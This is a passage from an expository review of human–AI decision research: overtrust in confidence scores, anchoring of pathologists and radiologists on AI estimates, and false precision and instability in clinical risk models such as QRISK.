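Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answers without a score, so they don't show whether an inflated score is worse than no score. The task was also harmless, and the researchers expect that people may be more cautious in medicine.

Comparing an inflated score with their own certainty, as the 75% user did in the example, may not protect a user, because seeing the score may change how certain they feel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) report that in a randomised experiment, people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. A user may therefore become more certain after seeing a high score without having learned anything more about the photo.

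### Logic puzzles with misleading labels

People also follow expressions of confidence that carry almost no information. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

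The screen described the AI's confidence as high, medium or low, without a number. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because researchers disagree about what the numbers mean. One earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Their experiment is therefore less direct evidence about percentages, but it addresses the same question of whether people believe a stated confidence.

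The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, as it was for 8 puzzles. For 7 others, the label was misleading because the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice for the remaining 5 had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

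The labels affected both kinds of mistake. For cases where participants started with the right answer and the AI's was wrong, Fregosi and colleagues compared how often people gave in with how often they stood firm, using an index on which 1 means the two were equally common. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence. The corresponding index for rejecting right advice after a wrong first answer was 0.53 with high confidence and about 6 with low confidence. People therefore rejected a great deal of right advice because it was labelled "low", even though they were very poor at the puzzles themselves.

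The 20-point gain is not a fair estimate of the benefit of a calibrated score. On those 8 puzzles, the advice was always right when confidence was high and always wrong when it was low, which is not true of any real score. The comparison also depends on which puzzles were in each category, since everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order. As in the photo experiments, there was no condition without a stated confidence.

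The experiment does clearly show that people readily take such labels at face value. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way 8 times and the wrong way 7 times, so it was about as useful as a coin toss. Participants followed the labels without being told this.

Fregosi and colleagues think people may nevertheless have sensed the difference, because they rated calibrated advice as more useful. But the average ratings differed by only 0.12 on a four-point scale (2.21 against 2.09). Ratings of advice with high and low confidence differed by about five times as much (2.48 against 1.87).

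### An argument for inflating scores

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that a confidence score should sometimes be too high on purpose. They used data from thousands of interactions to train a model of how people take up advice. In what they call an initial exploration, they found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's final answers, even when its original scores were well calibrated. Their measure of improvement included both accuracy and the person's own confidence.

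This need not contradict the photo experiments. Suppose a user is right 65% of the time and an AI 70%, but the user sticks to their own answers when the screen shows 70%. If they follow the AI when the screen shows 80%, their accuracy rises by 5 points. Following the AI at 80% lowers accuracy by 5 points for the user in the earlier example, because she was right 75% of the time. So inflating the score can only be a good policy if the developer knows how accurate the users are and how much they undervalue the advice. The developer would also have to keep the inflation hidden, because users who found out might lose trust in the predictions as well as the score, as they did in the photo experiment with the warning. Fregosi and colleagues raise a similar worry about demanding, high-stakes work, where users can't easily see that confidence doesn't match correctness.

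### Learning to discount a biased score

People can learn to correct an inflated score under the right conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and a score rounded to the nearest 10%. In each of 50 trials, participants only had to say whether the AI was right, and they immediately learned the answer.

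The AI was right half the time. Unknown to participants, the animation always had equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the score was the only useful cue. One group saw standard scores, which tended to be above 50% for right answers and below 50% for wrong ones. A second group had an overconfident AI, with scores of around 88% for right answers and around 50% for wrong ones, so the best rule was to accept its answer only when the score was above about 75%. A third group had an underconfident AI, and a fourth had one with reversed scores, which were higher when it was wrong.

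| AI's scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. Unlike the people who read a warning in the photo experiment, they came to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

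To describe this learning, Li and Steyvers fitted an equation that turns the score on the screen into the user's belief that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the score, $v$ is the user's belief, $b$ is the user's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to the score. If $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, the user's belief equals the score. At the start, the average values were about 0.60 for $b$ and 0.69 for $w$. With these values, the equation gives a belief of 65% for a score of 50%, 77% for 70%, 83% for 80%, and 93% for 95%. So an average new user would believe the AI more than its score warranted for scores up to about 87%, and slightly less than warranted above that. This fits the idea that moderately high scores are especially likely to produce overtrust, but individuals varied widely, and the curve comes from a fitted model, not from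 beliefs people reported.

After each trial, both values change in proportion to the user's surprise:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(g - v) \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \beta\,(g - v)\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The outcome $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates, which can differ between right and wrong answers. If both rates were 0.18, for example, a new user who saw the AI get a prediction wrong after giving it a score of 80% would lower their estimate of the chance that the next prediction with that score is right from 83% to 75%. A right answer would raise the estimate only to 84%, because the user already largely expected it. Over many predictions, users can learn how much to discount the scores without being told.

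The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These slow learners had mostly stopped responding to the score but had not learned that a high score meant the model was more likely to be wrong. People seem to correct more easily for a score that is consistently too high or too low than for one that ranks cases in the wrong order.

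The dot task was easier than most real ones, however. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. When the scores overlap heavily, a user can't discount the wrong answers without also discounting many of the right ones, which may partly explain the results with the city photos. Participants in the dot task also had no opinion of their own to defend, because the animation gave them no basis for one.

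Feedback may work less well when people do have an opinion. In three older experiments by Sieck and Arkes, participants judged from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than it. Neither learning the outcomes nor ordinary feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence in their own judgement. Only an enhanced form of calibration feedback, in the third experiment, did so, and it also made them use the equation more. The experiments concerned confidence in oneself rather than in a machine, but a doctor choosing between her own diagnosis and a program's needs to judge how far to trust each.

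### Where users get such feedback

The dot task gave participants 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. Some everyday tools give feedback almost as quickly. Someone who checks a spam folder can see at once whether the filter was right. In medicine, feedback is usually slower and often missing.

Suppose a dermatologist sees two lesions a week that a classifier labels "melanoma" with a score near 80%, and has all of them removed. The laboratory results come back days later, when she may no longer remember the score. She would need about 100 results to tell 70% accuracy from 80%, which would take about a year, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

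She may get hardly any feedback on lesions labelled "naevus, 80%", because doctors don't normally remove moles that look harmless. If one is a melanoma, the patient may return months later or go to another clinic. She would therefore learn much more about the program's false alarms than about the melanomas it misses, and could come to distrust its melanoma label while still trusting its naevus label too much.

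A hospital can learn from outcomes faster than any one doctor. Twenty dermatologists who each see two such melanoma cases a week would produce 100 outcomes in less than three weeks, and the developer could use them to correct the score for everyone. This would not help with the moles that nobody removes, and to check the scores for those moles, the hospital would have to follow up some of the patients it had sent home.

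## Pathologists' estimates after seeing the machine's number

Users need their own estimate to notice that a program's number is wrong, but seeing the number can change that estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this anchoring effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65, even though the wheel's number had nothing to do with the answer.

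A medical program's number, unlike the wheel's, usually carries information. A doctor who shifts an estimate towards it may be learning something or may be making the same mistake as the people watching the wheel, and the shift looks the same in both cases.

### Measuring the movement

As a formula, the weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees 60% on the screen and settles on 45%, the weight is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the pathologist instead moves away from the advice, from 30% to 24%, the weight is −0.2. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it takes extreme values when the two are close.

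*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Participants in one set of experiments moved about 45% of the way towards advice from algorithms, and general practitioners who saw an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.

### Counting tumour cells

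Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one staff member who was not a physician. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests because a sample with too little tumour DNA can produce a false negative. Pathologists normally estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree.

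Participants first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's percentage on the screen. They also saw which cells the AI had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The AI's mistakes were real errors by a cell detector, which the researchers trained on one collection of breast cancer images and then applied to images from that collection and two others, one of them of colorectal cancer. The detector was highly accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors in both directions on the rest. A hospital could see similar errors when it uses a program on unfamiliar material.

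Seeing the AI's number reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The mean weight of advice was 0.51, so the second estimate was typically about halfway between the person's first estimate and the AI's number.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the final estimate from the other two numbers:

$$F = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 A$$

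| Estimates | Coefficient for own first estimate ($\beta_1$) | Coefficient for AI's number ($\beta_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

For the same first estimate, if the AI's number is 10 points higher, the equation predicts a final estimate 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. The weight of advice was also greater under the countdown (0.54 against 0.48), with fairly good evidence for the difference (p = 0.017). *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the same tendency in people comparing photographs of faces.

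More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The weight they gave it fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years and people with over 15, though only two participants had under 5 years. The weight also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, but the evidence for this was borderline.

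Confidence in the second estimate had the opposite relationship with the weight, which rose by 0.08 per point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI makes people depend on it more. It could equally be that people feel surer because their estimate ended up close to the AI's.

A shift in an estimate matters most when it changes a decision. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. Participants moved to the AI's side of this cut-off 67 times, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38 (about 7% of all assisted estimates). So the AI reduced the average error but caused more wrong decisions at the cut-off than it corrected. This is possible because a small mistake, such as a move from 28% to 22%, can cross the cut-off when a large correction, such as one from 80% to 60%, does not.

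These spoiled decisions were no more frequent with the countdown, but they were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without it. Each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A prediction is not a confidence score

In this experiment, an AI output of "60%" was a prediction that 60 of every 100 cells were tumour cells, not a measure of the AI's confidence in that prediction.

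The result therefore applies most directly to predicted risk, where the doctor's estimate and the program's number are also on the same scale. Examples are the general practitioners judging cancer risk and a dermatologist who revises her estimate of the chance of melanoma after seeing a program's figure. The precision of the displayed number may also affect how far the doctor's estimate moves toward it.

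Li, Yang and colleagues found that a confidence score beside a label can shift the user's own certainty toward that score, but the tumour experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is.

### When halfway is the right distance

Moving halfway towards advice is often sensible. Suppose that neither the doctor nor the program tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If the doctor's typical error is $s_I$ and the program's is $s_A$, the best weight to give the advice is

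$$w = \frac{s_I^2}{s_I^2 + s_A^2}$$

If the doctor and the program are equally accurate, the best weight for the program's estimate is 0.5, and averaging reduces a typical error of 10 points to about 7. The best weight falls to 0.2 if the program's errors are twice as large as the doctor's, and rises to 0.8 if they are half as large.

The AI and the pathologists were about equally accurate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI was nearer the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. A weight of 0.51 on the AI's estimate is therefore close to ideal. It is well above the 30% that people usually give to advice, but 30% isn't necessarily the right weight.

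Anchoring should be easier to see when the AI's advice is bad. When the AI was nearer the truth, the coefficients were 0.26 for the participant's first estimate and 0.74 for the AI's number. When the AI was further off, they were 0.64 for the first estimate and 0.30 for the AI's number. Participants gave worse advice less weight but did not ignore it, which Rosbach and colleagues consider evidence of anchoring.

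Participants didn't know the true percentages, though, and someone who can't reliably recognise bad advice has to give it some weight to benefit from good advice. Advice can also help even when it is further from the truth than the first estimate. If the truth is 40%, the first estimate is 30% and the advice is 55%, moving 30% of the way towards the advice gives 37.5%, which reduces the error from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

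The design creates another difficulty, because participants looked at each image afresh after two weeks. If an image contains 60% tumour cells, a pathologist's first estimate, the AI's number and the pathologist's second estimate will all be around 60%, even if the pathologist never sees the AI's number. The equation would then give the AI's number a positive coefficient although it had no influence. If the AI and the first estimate were equally accurate and all the errors were unrelated, both coefficients could be not far below 0.5.

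The mean weight of 0.51 has a similar weakness. To avoid extreme values, Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement:

$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

This version gives 0.5 for the pathologist who moved from 30% to 45% after seeing 60%, just as the ordinary formula does. But suppose two pathologists ignore the AI's 60%. Both say 30% at first, and on a second look one says 20% and the other 40%. Their ordinary weights are −0.33 and 0.33, which average to zero. This version gives them weights of 0.20 and 0.33, so they seem to have moved, on average, about a quarter of the way towards the AI's number.

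The AI probably influenced the participants, since their errors fell and a second look alone would not obviously have reduced them. But the experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task without the AI, so we can't measure how much of the change was due to the AI.

### Face pairs with uninformative labels

Labels that carry no information, like the number on the wheel, avoid much of this difficulty. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested such labels outside medicine in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person or different people. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that either a computer or a human had made this decision.

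Each pair had the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were no more accurate than chance. The analysis covered 343 people, after the researchers excluded 33 who gave wrong answers about celebrity faces.

| Label | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was different people | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
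| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

False matches rose from 17% with the label "different people" to 25% with the label "same person". A computer's label had almost exactly the same effect as a human's, even though volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether the labels distracted people from the faces or changed how they judged them. They used two measures from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements:

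$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad c = -\frac{z(h) + z(f)}{2}$$

$h$ is the share of same-person pairs that people called "same", $f$ is the share of different-person pairs they called "same", and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much similarity they require before they answer "same".

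Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", too small a difference to rule out chance. The criterion differed more clearly, at 0.05 and 0.27 respectively. The labels seem to have made people more inclined to give one answer without making them noticeably better or worse at comparing faces.

This shows that a displayed judgement can pull people's answers even when it is worthless. They may still have been reasonable to follow the labels, because they had no way of knowing that the labels were worthless. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes a more troubling result from an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, in which participants followed the on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them.

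The bias may be stronger when the judgement is harder. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with and without face masks. According to the summary in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the bias appeared again and was larger when the faces were masked.

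Poor suggestions can also sway medical experts. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When an AI listed poor options to consider, clinicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% among clinicians without the AI. When the options were good, the share was 57.2% with the AI and 29.7% without it. The study used only three cases of each kind. Still, clinicians working alone almost never chose the poor plans, so the list probably drew attention to options they would otherwise have dismissed.

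### Recording one's own answer first

One possible remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers for each image before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

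| Result | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

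The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. These two effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly differed. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so neither group made full use of it. Because there were so few radiologists, only the difference in agreement has much statistical support, and even that is moderate.

The clearest sign of anchoring was that a few points of confidence had a large effect when they crossed the 60% cut-off set by the developers. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55–59% and 48% of those with 60–65%. Radiologists who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. Some increase is natural, because findings with higher scores are more often present, but it was much larger when the red triangle was visible from the start.

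The effect came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). They reported other flagged findings 76% and 65% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have taken more care when a mistake could endanger the animal, but they made this comparison only after seeing the results.

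Those who answered first changed 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about one in 20 of those on which they had disagreed with it. A person's own recorded answer may also act as an anchor, and reopening a finished case takes effort. This group was also less inclined to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. For findings they had reported and the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

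People sometimes give up their first answer more readily. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone and then showed them an AI's answers, after which accuracy rose from 37% to 50%. The participants were poor at the puzzles and had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they had good reason to reconsider. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that order was better.

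*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. The 70 physicians worked on written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4, which produced diagnoses and recommended next steps. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The data were compatible with anything from a 2-point disadvantage to an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI's opinion first.

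The physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and the evidence for this difference is reasonably good. This would be expected if they followed the AI more closely, since it scored 87% on its own. With a weaker program, following it more closely could have lowered their scores.

The trial also found a drawback of having physicians answer first that is specific to language models. The physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when it worked from the case alone. A second opinion that partly repeats the first can make a doctor more confident without adding much evidence. Developers could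 avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

It is unclear whether answering before seeing the AI's output takes longer. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in both groups. The physicians took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, though that difference could be due to chance. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that AI adds 78 seconds per case when radiologists read the scan first and saves 11 seconds when they see its marks from the start. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the same review, reading first lets radiologists practise their own skills, which they may need when the AI fails.

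Howard and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which an examiner and an algorithm judge independently and someone else combines the results. For tumour cells, a laboratory could record the pathologist's estimate and average it with the algorithm's, weighting each by past accuracy, so that neither estimate could influence the other. But the pathologist would lose the chance to reject a count that is obviously wrong, for example because the detector has mistaken inflammatory cells for tumour cells.

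## Heart-disease risk given to a decimal place

General practitioners in England use a calculator called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. It combines facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking into a predicted risk, for example 9.6%. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) examined QRISK when national guidelines set the threshold for prescribing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at 10%, so a patient with a risk of 9.6% would fall just below it.

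The figure 9.6% is false precision if the evidence behind it can't distinguish it from 9.2% or 10.3%. Some calculators show many more decimal places. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, give the example of a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One gives 2.1% and the other 5.05399%. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, even though the five decimal places make the second look exact.

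A predicted risk, like a confidence score, describes a group. The number can be wrong because the developers had data on too few patients (estimation uncertainty), because they could reasonably have built a different model (model uncertainty), or because today's patients differ from those in the data (applicability uncertainty). Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*.

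### How many patients a decimal place needs

Suppose a developer checks a score of 80% on 100 patients, and the prediction is correct for exactly 80 of them. The match looks perfect, but a true rate well away from 80% could have produced it by chance. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

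Here $p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of patients, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $p = 0.80$ and $n = 100$, the formula gives (0.819 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or about 71% to 87%. The developer can't rule out 73% or 85%, so they can't tell 80% from 80.4%.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patients. If 96 of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 9.6% had a heart attack or stroke, the interval would run from 7.9% to 11.6%, which includes the treatment threshold. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 330,000 patients with that score, each with ten years of records.

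A model can do better than this by pooling information from patients with other scores. Pate and colleagues rebuilt QRISK2, the version then in use, on the records of about 1.8 million women. For women with a risk between 9% and 10%, the usual 95% interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average, so the first decimal was uncertain even with that much data.

With fewer patients, the predictions can become very unstable. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, describe how developers can check this with the data they already have. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own patients, putting each patient back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. They build the model again on this sample, using the same method, and apply it to the original patients. After at least 200 repetitions,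 every patient has a long list of predicted risks. The instability for patient $i$ is the average distance of these from the original prediction:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\hat{p}_{bi} - \hat{p}_i\right|$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the original prediction, $\hat{p}_{bi}$ is the prediction from the $b$-th rebuilt model, and $B$ is the number of rebuilt models.

Riley and Collins tried this on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. The average distance was about 0.3 percentage points with all the records and 3 points with a random 300 of the patients. With the 300, someone with an original risk of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%. That sample, with only 21 deaths, is smaller than statisticians recommend. But even with 752 patients, the minimum under Riley and Collins's criteria, the predictions for someone at 40% ranged from about 20% to 60%.

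Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, ran a similar test for ten-year heart-disease risk. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from a very large set of patient records and built a model on each sample. The table shows the typical spread of predictions for the same woman, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%.

| Women in each sample | Spread for a woman at 9–10% | Chance that a patient at 14–15% scores below 10% |
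|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 14.4 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 points | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 2.3 points | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1.6 points | under 0.01% |

Some calculators in national guidelines were built on samples close to the smallest in this table. The main American one used data on 9,098 white women and 2,641 African-American women. The usual measure of performance hardly reveals the problem, because the models built on 10,000 women ranked patients by risk almost equally well.

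### One patient, several defensible models

Even millions of records can't settle which facts a model should use. To find out how much this choice matters, Pate and colleagues built a series of models in their 2019 study, each with the facts of the one before plus some more. They started with the facts in QRISK2 and took each addition from the medical literature. They then followed what happened to patients to whom the QRISK2 version gave a risk just below or just above 10%. These are the results for women:

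| Model | Middle 95% of new risks, women first at 9–10% | Women at 9–10% who rose to 10% or more | Women at 10–11% who fell below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts used in QRISK3, the next version | 8.0–13.5% | 21% | 43% |
| Plus alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart muscle and heavy use of health care | 7.7–16.1% | 23% | 54% |
| Plus calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 26% | 52% |
| Plus region | 4.6–15.5% | 27% | 55% |
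| Same model, missing measurements filled in differently | 4.4–16.3% | 29% | 57% |

For men, the values in the last row would be 4.6–15.8%, 29% and 57%. A patient just over the threshold was therefore more likely than not to drop below it under the fullest model.

The last row covers measurements that doctors never took. More than 60% of the patients had no cholesterol reading. When a reading is missing, the calculator uses the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Pate and colleagues replaced this average with a plausible value drawn to fit the rest of the patient's record, to imitate the effect a real measurement might have.

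The models performed almost equally well on the usual test, so a developer could have defended choosing any of them. For two women picked at random, every model had an 86% or 87% chance of giving the higher risk to the one who had a heart attack or stroke sooner.

Some of the variation from 4.4% to 16.3% comes from learning more about the patient, so the range should not be read as an error bar around 9.6%. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a predicted risk of 9.6%, and 96 have a heart attack or stroke. Of the 200 who take many prescription drugs, 40 do (20%), and of the other 800, 56 do (7%). Predicting 9.6% for everyone is correct if the model ignores prescriptions, but a model that includes them should predict 20% for the first group and 7% for the second. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Each person belongs to countless groups with different risks, and as Barreñada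 and colleagues point out, there is no single true risk for the individual. The decimal in 9.6% can at best be accurate for the group that the developers happened to define.

### When the patients change

Adding the calendar year produced the biggest changes in the study. Among patients with the same recorded risk factors, the rate of heart attacks and strokes fell by about 4% a year between 1998 and 2015. Over ten years, that is a fall of about a third, which would reduce a risk of 9.6% to about 6.5%. A model that ignores the calendar year will therefore overestimate the risk for recent patients.

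Pate and colleagues estimated that in 2016 about 6.7 million people in England had a risk of at least 10% according to QRISK2, and that the fullest model would have moved 3.8 million of them below the threshold. This estimate is less certain than the fall in the rate, because it assumes the trend continued beyond the data. Part of the fall may be due to statins that doctors prescribed because of such calculators, although the rate fell among statin users too. QRISK's developers regularly refit the model to newer data, which should remove some of the error.

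Risk varies with place as well as time. Among women with the same recorded risk factors, the rate was 17% above the national average in the North West and 11% below it in London. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* reports that accounting for differences between general practices also substantially changed QRISK3's predictions for individuals.

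Barreñada and colleagues compared all three kinds of doubt in a study of ovarian tumours. They created 594 ways of building a model by varying the modelling method, the way of measuring and recording the tumours, and the hospital that supplied the data (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They used each way on 100 random samples, building one model per sample, and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

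When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. At a risk threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of those models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient needed specialist surgery, only slightly below the 12% with 400 patients. The larger samples were synthetic, and the spread may exaggerate the disagreement among careful developers because it gives equal weight to all 594 methods, although Barreñada and colleagues preferred one. On the other hand, every model used the same six facts about the patient, so the study leaves out the choice of which facts to use, which Pate and colleagues examined.

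Giving statins to people whom one of these models puts above the threshold can still reduce heart disease in the population, even if another good model would have picked partly different people. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) makes this point, but adds that most consultations aim to help one particular patient, who will want to know how reliable the number is for them.

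### What readers do with decimals

Witteman and colleagues tested how people respond to decimal places in risk estimates. They asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using an online calculator for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Whatever participants entered, the calculator showed a risk close to 2%, with up to three decimal places. About ten minutes after the last questions on the calculator, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall the number.

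| Decimals | Example | Found the number highly believable | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.13% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.133% | 42% | 43% | 94% |

The large drop in exact recall isn't a fair comparison, because people shown decimals had more digits to remember and lose nothing by forgetting the last one. The differences in rough recall and belief are real but tiny. On a six-point scale, the average belief rating was 4.35 for whole numbers and 4.19 for three decimals. People also tended to feel that the risk was slightly larger when it was given with decimals. There was no sign that decimals help, but the risk was imaginary and always close to 2%, so the results may not hold for a patient who has just heard that her own risk is 9.6%.

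There was a hint that decimal places can mislead. Participants later saw a second number with more or fewer decimal places and compared the two. Most saw no difference, but 20% thought the longer number was more scientific, while 11% thought the shorter one was. Similarly, 25% thought the longer number was more precise, and 13% thought the shorter one was.

Decimals may also strengthen anchoring. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people moved less far from a precise starting number than from a round one. Janiszewski and Uy propose that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. A doctor who raises a risk estimate because the patient's father died young of a heart attack might go up in whole points from 10% and stop at 13%, but go up in tenths from 9.6% and stop at 10.5%.

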